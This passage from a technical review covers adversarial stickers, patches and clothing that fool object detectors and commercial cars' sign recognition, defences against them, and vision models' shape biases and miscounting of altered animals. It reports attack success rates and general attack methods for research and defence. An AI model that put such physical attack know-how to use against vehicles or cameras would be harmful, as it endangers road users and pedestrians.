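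Overall, the printed patches worked in 45 percent of views and the pasted ones in 52 percent. These averages are close because the pasted patches greatly overestimated the printed ones' success in some views and greatly underestimated it in others. From less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the pasted patches worked 60 percent of the time and the printed ones 0.2 percent. Beyond three metres and nearly face-on, the printed patches worked 25 percent of the time and the pasted ones 14 percent.

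These patches targeted a classifier, so the percentages don't carry over directly to detectors, but they show that a digital test can be badly wrong about a particular view even when its average looks reasonable. Physical tests can also mislead. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes many studies for presenting isolated successes, which give little evidence of where a patch stops working.

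### Testing the stickers on real cars

Most tests on traffic signs had used research models, not the systems in cars people buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They didn't have access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers to fool two publicly available detectors and checked whether they also fooled the cars.

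The researchers recreated three published sign-hiding attacks that had no public code. Their versions worked about as well as the originals or better on the models the attacks were designed for. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, depending on which signs each car could recognize. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

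In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognized the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car model, it failed every time. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers had reported when transferring them to other models.

One possible reason is that many cars store a sign once they have detected it. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. The detector may process each video frame only once, but a car captures many frames as it approaches a sign, and one correct detection can be enough.

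### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

To hide a sign from a car that stores detections, an attack has to work throughout the approach. To make the car report a sign that isn't there, it may only have to work once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m short intervals, each long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack works in each interval with probability x, then:

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

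chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and five intervals, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3 percent and the chance of creating a false one is about 97 percent. A laboratory test that averaged over the intervals would give 50 percent for both.

The researchers applied this reasoning to printed attacks they had tested outdoors against the detectors the attacks were designed to fool. One attack hid a stop sign 57 percent of the time on average. It always worked beyond 25 metres, but only 10 percent of the time between 5 and 10 metres. They estimated a 6.6 percent chance that it would hide the sign for the whole approach.

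The formulas treat the intervals as independent. That assumption is doubtful because the sticker and the light change little from one moment to the next. If an attack tends to work throughout an approach or not at all, storing signs has less effect than the formulas imply.

Storage also can't explain all the car results. The one car that didn't store signs resisted all six attacks tested on it, while the car that failed twice did store them. Poor transfer to unfamiliar software probably accounts for much of the low success rate. The slow speed may have helped the cars too. A car has many more chances to detect a sign at 5 mph, when it takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, than at 30 mph, when it takes less than 4 seconds.

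False signs have been far more successful. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described stickers that make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on two commercial cars, driving past ten times in each set-up (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning in 97 percent of runs. In their survey of 121 people, only 21 percent thought such images showed a real sign. The high success rate fits the argument about stored signs, although these images also transferred unusually well between research models.

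### How much a laboratory success rate tells us

A high attack success rate in the laboratory shows that someone with a copy of the model can exploit a weakness in it. That matters for any product built on a publicly available detector. But the probability that a camera or car will fail also depends on whether the attack transfers to the detector it uses, how the view changes over time and what the system does with each detection.

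The harm also depends on what else an attacker could do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is easier than designing a sticker. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind. This is a good reason to worry less about hidden stop signs, but it applies less to false signs that most people wouldn't recognize as signs, or to clothing that hides a pedestrian.

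An attack with a low success rate in the lab can still work on a real car. One of the two attacks that worked on a commercial car had transferred to other models only 18.9 percent of the time in its original paper, yet it hid the stop sign from that car in all three runs.

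## Can a detector be trained or built to resist attack?

Most of the detectors attacked in the experiments so far had no protection. The most common defence is to train a detector on attacked images. This helps, but it takes extra time and lowers accuracy. Some published defences are also much weaker than their designers reported.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training process:

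choose the weights θ that minimise the average of [ max L(x + δ, θ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The part in square brackets is the attacker's search for the worst allowed change against the current weights. The outer part is ordinary training, except that the detector learns from the attacked image and the correct boxes. If the image shows a dog, the software computes a perturbation that makes the detector miss the dog, then adjusts the weights so the detector finds it anyway. The old perturbation may no longer be the worst for the new weights, so the next round needs a new search.

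Each step of that search takes about as much computing as a step of ordinary training, so ten steps per image make training roughly ten times as long. Li and colleagues used a faster method called FreeAT. A single backward pass from the loss can give the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so FreeAT updates both at once. It uses each batch of images four times in a row and goes through the dataset a quarter as often, which keeps the total computing close to that of ordinary training. In their test, a Faster R-CNN trained this way had an AP50 of 32.2 under attack, compared with 32.4 for the full ten-step version.

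The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On clean images, the 30 ImageNet models scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the same architectures with ordinary training, and only one scored higher than its counterpart. If, as Ilyas and colleagues theorize, some patterns are useful in ordinary photographs but easy for an attacker to reverse, adversarial training may lower accuracy by teaching the network to do without them.

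Detectors can lose even more. On PASCAL VOC, adversarial training lowered a Faster R-CNN's AP50 on clean images from 80.4 to 58.5.

### The defence that scored 0.7

Li and colleagues also retested three published defences on SSD. One of them, AARD, uses an extra network to distinguish attacked images from normal ones, so that different parts of the detector can specialise in each kind. Its designers had reported an AP50 of 41.5 under an attack on its classification. Li and colleagues used the designers' code and trained model, with the same limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel value. They changed only the attacker's step size, and AP50 fell to 0.7.

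| SSD version | Clean images | Attack on classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 |
| MTD (published variant) | 55.3 | 19.6 |
| CWAT (published variant) | 54.2 | 21.0 |

Earlier tests had used steps as large as the total change allowed, which was 8 levels per pixel. If an attack starts from the original image and moves in steps of that size, each pixel can only end up 8 levels lower, unchanged or 8 levels higher. Steps of 2 levels allow nine possible values and let the attack correct its course. Li and colleagues found that AARD's extra network worked only against large changes, and that a series of small ones easily got past it.

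AARD lost less than one point on clean images, which was a warning sign because every version that really resisted the attack lost more than 20. The two published variants of adversarial training did no better overall than the plain method.

A fair test therefore assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defence and computes gradients through the whole system, including any added parts. The attacker should take many steps, try several step sizes, and target the classes, the boxes and both together. The detector's robustness is its lowest score across these attacks.

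Even then, the result is only an upper limit on how robust the detector is, because someone may find a better attack. Researchers usually test classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Li and colleagues didn't use it because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks suit only classifiers.

### Starting from a robust backbone

The defences that Li and colleagues retested all started from a backbone trained to classify ordinary images, and added attacked images only when training the complete detector. The detector then has to learn robustness from a fairly small dataset. PASCAL VOC has only 16,551 training images, and adversarial training needs a lot of data.

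To fix this, they started from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, but changed the backbone's weights at only a tenth of the normal rate so that it wouldn't lose what it had learned.

| Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC | Clean images | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
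| Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial training, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The robust backbone raised the score under the attack on classes from 19.0 to 32.2. It also raised the clean score from 58.5 to 69.7, recovering about half of the accuracy that adversarial training had removed. Using each batch of images twice instead of four times raised the clean score further, to 75.7, but lowered the score under attack to 25.7.

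Most of the robustness came from the backbone. The detector still scored 30.0 under attack when the researchers froze the backbone, but only 21.2 when they trained it at the full rate with the same optimizer. A detector with an ordinary backbone stayed well behind even after much longer adversarial training, so extra computing doesn't explain the gain. Training a robust backbone takes three or four times as long as training an ordinary one, but several robust backbones are free to download.

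The rest of the detector mattered much less. With the same kind of robust backbone, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR scored 25.5, 25.2 and 27.7 on COCO under attack. A more modern backbone raised all three to about 32. Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows from layer to layer, so it's easier to suppress in the backbone than later. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that every later stage depends on the backbone's features.

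### Limiting what each layer can do

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the attacks used in training. Lébé and colleagues instead built a detector, LipSSD, whose layers can't enlarge a change in their input. A network's sensitivity is at most the product of its layers' sensitivities, so if no layer can enlarge a change, the network can't either.

Shrinking the weights would achieve this, but it would also weaken the useful signal. Suppose a layer doubles its input in one direction and halves it in another. Dividing all the weights by 2 reduces these factors to 1 and 0.25. After ten such layers with the same directions, a signal in the weaker direction shrinks to about a millionth of its original size.

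LipSSD's convolutions are therefore built to be close to rotations, which change a signal's direction but not its length. Ordinary networks also lose information when they set negative values to zero. LipSSD instead sorts the values within small groups, which preserves their total size.

The limit doesn't cover the whole detector. One pooling layer can still triple a change, and the part that adjusts the boxes has no limit. Lébé and colleagues left that part unconstrained because they don't know how well constrained layers can predict continuous values like box coordinates.

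LipSSD was never trained on attacked images, but its AP50 on PASCAL VOC under an attack on the classes was 16.6, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary SSD. On clean images, LipSSD scored 56.6 and the ordinary SSD scored 78.7. A version of LipSSD with looser constraints scored 65.1 on clean images but only 7.4 under attack. Part of the drop on clean images may come from having to train the backbone from scratch, because existing pretrained weights don't satisfy the constraints.

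These scores aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Lébé and colleagues limited the total size of a perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. Their limit in this test was 3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 300×300 image, that is about 1.5 brightness levels per value. Changing every value by 8 levels would give a total of about 16.

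The loss of accuracy was much smaller on simpler tasks. On KITTI, a set of street scenes with only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, LipSSD scored 76.8 on clean images, compared with 79.8 for the ordinary SSD. Under a weaker attack on the classes, LipSSD scored 65.3 and the ordinary SSD scored 22.9.

Lébé and colleagues also combined the looser version with adversarial training and tested the combination against a stronger attack, with a limit of 5.

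| Test | Adversarially trained SSD | Same training plus layer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Attack on classes (used in training) | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Attack on boxes (used in training) | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The gain was about 15 points against mislabelling and about 2 to 5 points against the other three attacks that were not part of the training. The combined detector did slightly worse on the attacks it had trained on. Without adversarial training, the looser version scored only 2.7 under the attack on classes, so the limits add to adversarial training but can't replace it. The limits double the training time but don't slow the finished detector. Researchers don't yet have a good way to limit the attention layers in transformers, which rules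 out many of the newest detectors.

### Training against patches and clothing

Training against invisible perturbations doesn't necessarily protect a detector against printed patches, or the other way round. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors on both at once. For about half of the objects in each image, their method works as follows:

1. Choose a random square inside the object's box and divide it into 64 small tiles.
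2. Compute the gradient, and keep the half of the tiles where changes affect the loss most.
3. Change the pixel values in those tiles by up to 64 levels.

It also changes each pixel value in the image by up to 4 levels. The researchers then tested how well a Faster R-CNN detected people wearing a patch or simulated adversarial clothing when the attacker knew the defence. The table gives the AP50 scores.

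| Training | Clean images | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Against invisible perturbations, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Ten other defences, most of which try to find and remove a patch or filter out its effects, scored no more than 6 against either kind of clothing. Training against invisible perturbations did much better, although it was not designed for clothing.

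A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch, slightly worse than with no defence, and less than 2 against the clothing. Adding the faint changes across the whole image to the training raised the score against the patch to 72.8. Making the training patches much bigger didn't help, possibly because they hid too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

PBCAT's scores may not hold up against other clothing. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a shirt and trousers to defeat nine defences at once. When two people wearing the printed clothes turned in a circle in front of a camera, the undefended Faster R-CNN missed them in 96 percent of the images, and each defended version missed them in more than 64 percent. A detector trained against invisible perturbations had an average precision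 of only 5.97 on people in a digital test that used a pattern computed specifically for that detector. PBCAT wasn't among the nine defences, so its performance against these clothes is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a defence's success can depend on the size of the patch. A defence that limits unusually strong features kept average precision above 53 against a normal-sized patch, compared with 37.3 without the defence. This advantage disappeared when they made the patch's sides 1.5 times as long and optimised the patch against the defence.

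Training may not require deliberately computed patches. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, had only 780 training images from an aerial camera and found adversarial training very unstable with so few. Instead, they put patches of random pixels on the cars and blacked out everything outside the cars' boxes for part of the training. Their detector's average confidence in the cars was 0.62 against a patch computed with full knowledge of the detector. Other defences reached only 0.14 to 0.30, even though most of them faced a patch computed against the underlying detector rather than the defence itself. Random patches alone gave only 0.25, so most of the gain came from removing the background. But variations of the attack reduced the confidence to as low as 0.48, just under the usual threshold for reporting a car.

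### A detector that keeps changing

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, measured how well a detector resists attacks that differ from the ones in training. They trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, then tested it on other objects. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the range across patches.

| Attacked object | No defence | Trained on attacked stop signs | AdROD |
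|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 38–85 | 9–19 | 15–22 |
| Traffic light | 44–73 | 23–48 | 10–20 |
| Car | 87–91 | 50–61 | 25–29 |
| Person | 59–69 | 65–68 | 9–17 |

Adversarial training worked very well on stop signs, somewhat on cars and traffic lights, and not at all on people. A developer who tested it only on stop signs would greatly overestimate how well it protects pedestrians.

AdROD, their own defence, trains only on normal images. For each video frame, it uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors. Each detector shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image in its own way and has learned to recognise objects in images shuffled that way. A patch that defeats one detector often fails on another, and the attacker can't know in advance which detectors will run. When the detectors disagree strongly about whether something is an object, AdROD keeps the detection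 because the disagreement may be a sign of an attack.

AdROD's AP50 on clean COCO images was 54.1, compared with 56.2 for the undefended detector. But running ten detectors cut the speed on a small onboard computer from 67 frames per second to 5.4. A second mode runs the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack and hardly slowed the detector otherwise. With a printed patch on a real stop sign, the attack succeeded in 5.8 percent of frames in the second mode, compared with 2.5 percent when all ten detectors ran continuously. The second mode can't help if the detector never found the object, and neither mode protects against fake objects.

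Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how AdROD generates its detectors. The best of these attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an attacker who knew only the original detector. The small difference is encouraging, but the attacks may have been weak. Patches computed against ten random versions at once fooled the undefended detector only 22 to 33 percent of the time, while the simple attack fooled it 73 percent of the time. The search may have missed strong patches, as it did with AARD when the steps were large.

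### What a guarantee can cover

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Such proofs are much harder for detectors than for classifiers. A detector outputs a varying number of boxes, and NMS can delete one box because of a small change in another. The proof also has to show that the box stays in roughly the right place.

One method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each copy, and takes the median of the results. Lébé and colleagues note that the original version needed 2,000 runs for each image. At 67 runs per second, the speed of Wu and colleagues' undefended detector, that would take about 30 seconds.

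*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a defence against patches that hide objects. It masks a different part of the image in each of several copies, so that some copies no longer contain the patch, and runs an ordinary detector on each copy. For some objects, it can then prove that no single patch within the stated limits could hide them. Wu and colleagues found that it took about 97 times as long to run as an ordinary detector. In their tests, attacks on stop signs still succeeded 29 to 76 percent of the time, partly because masking a patch on the sign also masks some of the sign. These failures don't contradict the guarantee, which holds only for the objects it was proved for.

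Other researchers analyse the network's calculations directly, but only for very small or simplified detectors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a cut-down YOLOv2 that takes images of 52×52 pixels, while a 1000×600 photograph has more than 200 times as many. The proof only had to show that the detector would still find the right object with at least one box. *VerifIoU* (2024) describes how to prove that the predicted box around a single airport runway will still overlap the true box enough, but leaves NMS and standard detectors such as YOLO for future work.

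### The best scores so far

The best COCO score depends on the kind of attack. When the attacker put a patch on each object, covering 1 to 5 percent of its box, a Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT had an AP50 of 37.8. Against changes to the whole image, Li and colleagues achieved the highest scores in these studies. They added layers to a robust backbone and shrank the rest of the detector to keep the speed about the same. Their best Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 33.3 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels, and a redesigned FCOS matched it. Small objects remained a particular weakness. When precision under attack was also averaged over stricter IoU thresholds, the Faster R-CNN scored 30.0 on large objects and 7.8 on small ones.

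On clean images, the same Faster R-CNN scored 56.5, so the attack still removed 23 points. An ordinary Faster R-CNN with an older backbone scores 62.2 on clean images, and Feng and colleagues' detector scores 77.3, more than twice what the best robust detectors score under either kind of attack.

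## What does a network rely on when the object itself is altered?

Networks can fail on altered objects even when the alteration involves no computed pattern. Researchers have tested them on images of a cat with an elephant's skin, an animal with its parts rearranged, a school bus on its side and a puma with a fifth leg. People usually recognize the object and notice what is odd about it. Networks often don't, and their mistakes show which properties of an object they depend on.

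Most of these experiments tested classifiers. The results matter for detectors because a detector's backbone usually starts out as a classifier. But training on images labeled with boxes changes the backbone's features, and a detector also has to find where an object ends, which may make it rely more on outlines. A weakness in classifiers is therefore a good reason to test detectors for it, but it doesn't prove that detectors share the weakness.

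### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which the outline of one object contains the texture of another. In the best-known one, a cat has the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. They showed the pictures to people and to classifiers. The answer "cat" follows the shape and the answer "elephant" follows the texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the two:

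shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 such pictures, 200 by shape, 600 by texture and 200 as something else. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25 percent. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report that adults average about 96 percent and networks usually score 20 to 40 percent.

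Ordinary training does little to make a network learn outlines, because the network can label many of the images correctly from texture alone. Photographs of elephants nearly always show elephant skin, and a patch of skin looks much the same whichever way the elephant is facing.

In a method now called stylised training, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings to make texture useless. Brushstrokes replaced skin and fur, so the network had to learn labels from the remaining features. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent after ordinary training.

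The classifiers were also tested as backbones for Faster R-CNN. On ordinary PASCAL VOC photographs, the detector's AP50 was 70.7 with the usual backbone and 70.6 with the one trained only on repainted pictures. It was 75.1 with a backbone trained on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary ones. So a backbone's training carries over to the detector, but a high shape bias alone brought no improvement.

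That experiment didn't include objects with swapped textures. The closest test of detectors is probably the set of sketches in COCO-O, since a sketch keeps an object's outline and drops most of its texture. The standard Faster R-CNN scores poorly on those sketches, as it would if it relied heavily on texture. But sketches also lack colour and shading, so texture may not explain the whole drop.

### Sixteen pieces, two animals

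A network can use the shapes of an object's parts without using its configural shape, which is how the parts are arranged. A rabbit's ears are on top of its head, and its head is in front of its body, but a network may be able to identify the rabbit from its ears alone, wherever they are in the picture.

Brendel and Bethge showed in 2019 that a classifier can recognize many objects without relating their distant parts. Their BagNets have receptive fields of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels, so no unit can relate an ear to a tail. A BagNet combines evidence from small patches without using their positions, much as a spam filter might count suspicious words without looking at their order. The three versions still label 41, 55 and 61 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, choosing from 1,000 classes.

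Ordinary classifiers have much larger receptive fields, but they don't necessarily use them to relate parts. Baker and Elder (2022) tested this by cutting silhouettes of animals in half across the middle, flipping the bottom half and rejoining the halves. People found these animals harder to recognize, but the classifiers did about as well as before. Nearly all the local contours were still there, and the classifiers apparently relied mostly on those.

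Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that plain silhouettes hide some differences. They built a stricter test from visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

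An image generator made the pairs. It starts with random noise and removes a little at each step to produce an image that matches a text description. For these pairs, it calculated two corrections at each step, one to make the picture look more like the first animal and one to make the shuffled picture look more like the second. It then undid the shuffle in the second correction and combined the two.

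The test has 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal. A classifier's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly. A classifier that judged each piece separately and added up the evidence would reach the same total for both pictures, so it would give them the same label and score zero. Random guessing among the nine animals would score 1.2 percent on average, or 1 in 81.

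| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained to match images with text | 75.0 | 77.8 |

The two ViT-B/16 models are the same kind of transformer and about equally accurate on ImageNet, yet one solved 17 of the 72 pairs and the other 56. The best of the 86 classifiers came close to the human score. BagNets could have used the borders where two pieces meet, but their low scores suggest that these borders contain little useful information.

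Differences in training images may also explain part of the gap between the two transformers. The generator drew all the animals as paintings in black on a grey background. SigLIP learned from captioned images, which probably included many paintings, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. A classifier that can't recognize a painted wolf gets the answer wrong even if it relates the parts well.

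A second analysis suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. Doshi and colleagues compared the features that networks compute for different pictures. In a ResNet-50, which scored 16.7 percent, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal, through the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with text, this was true only in the earlier layers. By the last layers, two wolves made of different pieces had more similar features than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces.

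### Why more shape bias didn't help

Stylised training and adversarial training raised shape bias a lot but had little or no effect on the configural shape score.

One reason is that shape bias is a ratio. If training removes most of the texture answers, the classifier in the earlier example might name the shape in 200 pictures, the texture in 50 and something else in 750. Its shape bias would rise from 25 to 80 percent, although it would recognize no more shapes than before. Doshi and colleagues raised the shape bias of ordinary classifiers without retraining them, by removing the texture from the background of the test pictures. The increase was about as large as the one from stylised training.

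The other reason is that neither kind of training forces a network to relate distant parts of an object. A repainted wolf still has a wolf's ears and snout, so a network can learn those and ignore how they are arranged. Adversarial training discourages fine patterns that an attacker can easily reverse, but a coarse local pattern can survive the attack just as well as a whole outline. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which pixels mattered most to a stylised ResNet-50, they often found small fragments rich in texture.

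Across all the classifiers, the configural score also predicted other strengths better than shape bias did. Its correlation with a preference for the object over the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. Its correlation with resistance to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. These relationships may not be causal, since the best classifiers also tended to have more varied training data.

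### What happens when patches can't see far

A transformer relates distant parts of an image through attention, so Doshi and colleagues blocked attention between distant patches in DINOv2, one layer at a time. The model divides an image into a 16×16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and they let each patch attend only to patches at most one or two steps away. The configural score fell sharply when they did this in a middle layer, and much less in an early or late one. When they instead blocked attention only to nearby patches, the score hardly changed.

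Two steps cover 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram piece. With attention restricted to this distance, a patch in that layer can attend to at most the nearer part of a neighbouring piece, and to nothing on the other side of the animal. The result fits the idea that the middle layers determine how the pieces fit together. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, as expected from its low score.

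The comparison isn't quite even, though, because blocking distant patches removes far more information than blocking nearby ones. A patch in the middle of the image has 13 patches within two steps, including itself, and 243 beyond them. Some of the damage may therefore come from the amount of information removed rather than the distance.

In these results, DINOv2 and SigLIP capture the arrangement of an image's parts in one pass, which counts against the idea that a network has to process an image repeatedly to do so. Some of the 86 classifiers had brain-inspired recurrence or feedback, but one-pass transformers scored highest. Those transformers also had much more training data, so their scores don't show that recurrence is useless.

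Doshi and colleagues didn't test detectors. RF-DETR uses a DINOv2 backbone, so it starts from features that capture configural shape fairly well. But training on COCO may change those features, and some of RF-DETR's layers restrict attention to parts of the image, so DINOv2's score of 61 percent may not apply to RF-DETR.

Relating distant patches can also do harm if they don't belong to the same object. In *Learning Object Focused Attention*, Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025) trained transformers to avoid this, using COCO's object outlines to penalise the network when, for example, a patch on a dog attends to anything except the dog. On COCO photographs, this keeps only about a fifth of the connections between patches. The researchers report that their classifiers captured the overall shape of objects better than ordinary transformers in a test with shuffled patches, and were less sensitive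 to changed backgrounds.

The method needs the outlines only during training and adds no work afterwards. It resembles what Rosenfeld and colleagues did by hand when they blanked the pixels around the cat that YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra, but here the network learns to ignore the surroundings in a single pass, without being given the cat's location.

### A bus on its side

Turning an object changes neither its texture nor its parts, but it can change its outline completely. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects and ran image classifiers on the images. For objects that they recognized easily in the usual poses, the classifiers gave the wrong label in 97 percent of all possible poses. For example, they mistook a school bus on its side for a snowplough.

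This experiment also tested a detector, YOLOv3, which was trained on COCO instead of ImageNet. Of the poses that the classifier Inception-v3 got wrong, a ResNet-50 classifier also failed on 99.4 percent, and YOLOv3 failed on 75.5 percent. The weakness therefore carries over to at least one detector with a different backbone and different training photographs.

Neither percentage measures how often a network fails in everyday use. The 97 percent figure counts every orientation of an object equally, including views from directly below that almost nobody sees. The 75.5 percent figure covers only poses on which another network had already failed, so YOLOv3's failure rate over all poses could be quite different.

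Later classifiers do better, mainly because of their training data. Abbas and Deny (2023) tested 38 of them on objects in unusual poses. On average, accuracy was 29.5 percent lower than for upright objects, but it was only 14.5 percent lower for the best network, which was trained on about 300 million images. Architecture made little difference. People still did better, at least when they had enough time to look.

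A larger collection of photographs probably helps because it contains more views of each object. People rarely photograph a bus from underneath, but an animal that moves around sees the same object from many sides. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained ordinary transformers on what a moving animal would see. The networks depended on colour at first and on shape later. By varying the training images, the researchers found that this shift was caused by the number of different views of the same object.

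### A puma with five legs

A detector that labels a five-legged dog "dog" is still right. The extra leg matters when someone asks about the dog's legs, and only a model that takes questions can answer incorrectly. The tests in this part therefore use vision-language models (VLMs).

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, making 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models of the time, "How many legs does this animal have?" The models made no mistakes in a check with unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, their average accuracy was 2.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got every picture wrong, and GPT-4.1, the best of the five, was right 9.5 percent of the time.

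When the model miscounted legs, it gave the usual number 94 percent of the time, so the errors weren't random. Models made the same kind of mistake with other familiar things, such as counting three stripes on an Adidas-like logo that had four.

The models' strong prior for four legs helps explain the mistake but doesn't justify it. A fifth leg in plain view is strong evidence, and most people counted the legs correctly after two seconds.

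Information about the number of legs seems to get lost after the model has processed the image. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to count legs from the features that a VLM's vision part produces, and it was right 95 percent of the time. If that result holds generally, the fifth leg is present in the features and the language part doesn't use it. But the classifier may have picked up other traces of the editing, so the result doesn't prove that the features contain a leg count.

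This failure therefore differs from the preference for texture, which arises in the backbone itself. A detector with the same backbone but no language part might not have the problem, though the only way to tell is to test whether it can find legs.

### Do newer models count the legs?

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 VLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of generated pictures. In each pair, one picture was normal and the other showed an unusual number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. Each question offered four possible answers.

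On the normal pictures, the models averaged 91.6 percent and people 98.9 percent. On the altered ones, the models averaged 49.5 percent and people 97.5 percent. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9 percent, but only 47.5 percent on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, did better on the altered pictures, at 64.6 and 62.1 percent. In about three quarters of all errors on altered pictures, the wrong answer was the usual number.

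The human score of 97.5 percent may overstate how accurate a typical person is, because it counts the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, which hides individual mistakes. If each person independently gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, the majority would still be right about 98 percent of the time. Even so, people certainly do better than the models here.

Models gave the usual number of parts for about two thirds of the pictures with a part missing, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added. This makes sense because when only three of a horse's legs are visible in an ordinary photograph, the fourth is nearly always behind another one, so four is normally a good answer.

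Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models depend more on the picture.

| Change | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures (points) |
|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 4.3 |
| Warn the model that some pictures may be altered | 4.3 |
| Let the model reason before it answers (four open models) | 3.8 |
| Increase attention to the relevant parts (14 open models) | 3.3 |

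Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture of the parrot, not the word, triggers the usual answer. The gain from blurring supports this, since a blurred parrot is harder to recognize. But all the gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people. The last gain is also a best case, because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best for each model.

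The score of 49.5 percent can't be compared with the 2.1 percent of 2025 because the pictures are too different. Five heads on a giraffe are much easier to notice than one extra leg on a puma. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) describes another test, in which GPT-5 answered 93.2 percent of counting questions correctly for the original images and 15.1 percent for the altered ones. On images from industry, though, GPT-5 scored higher on the altered versions (85.1 percent) than on the originals (72.6 percent), so models don't always answer based on what an object usually looks like.

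None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main test. The newest models may well do better when they can reason at length or zoom in. In the 2025 study, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40 percent as the reasoning got longer, then fell. One model, o4-mini, could crop and enlarge pictures, but it used its tools for only 30 percent of the questions and gained about two points.

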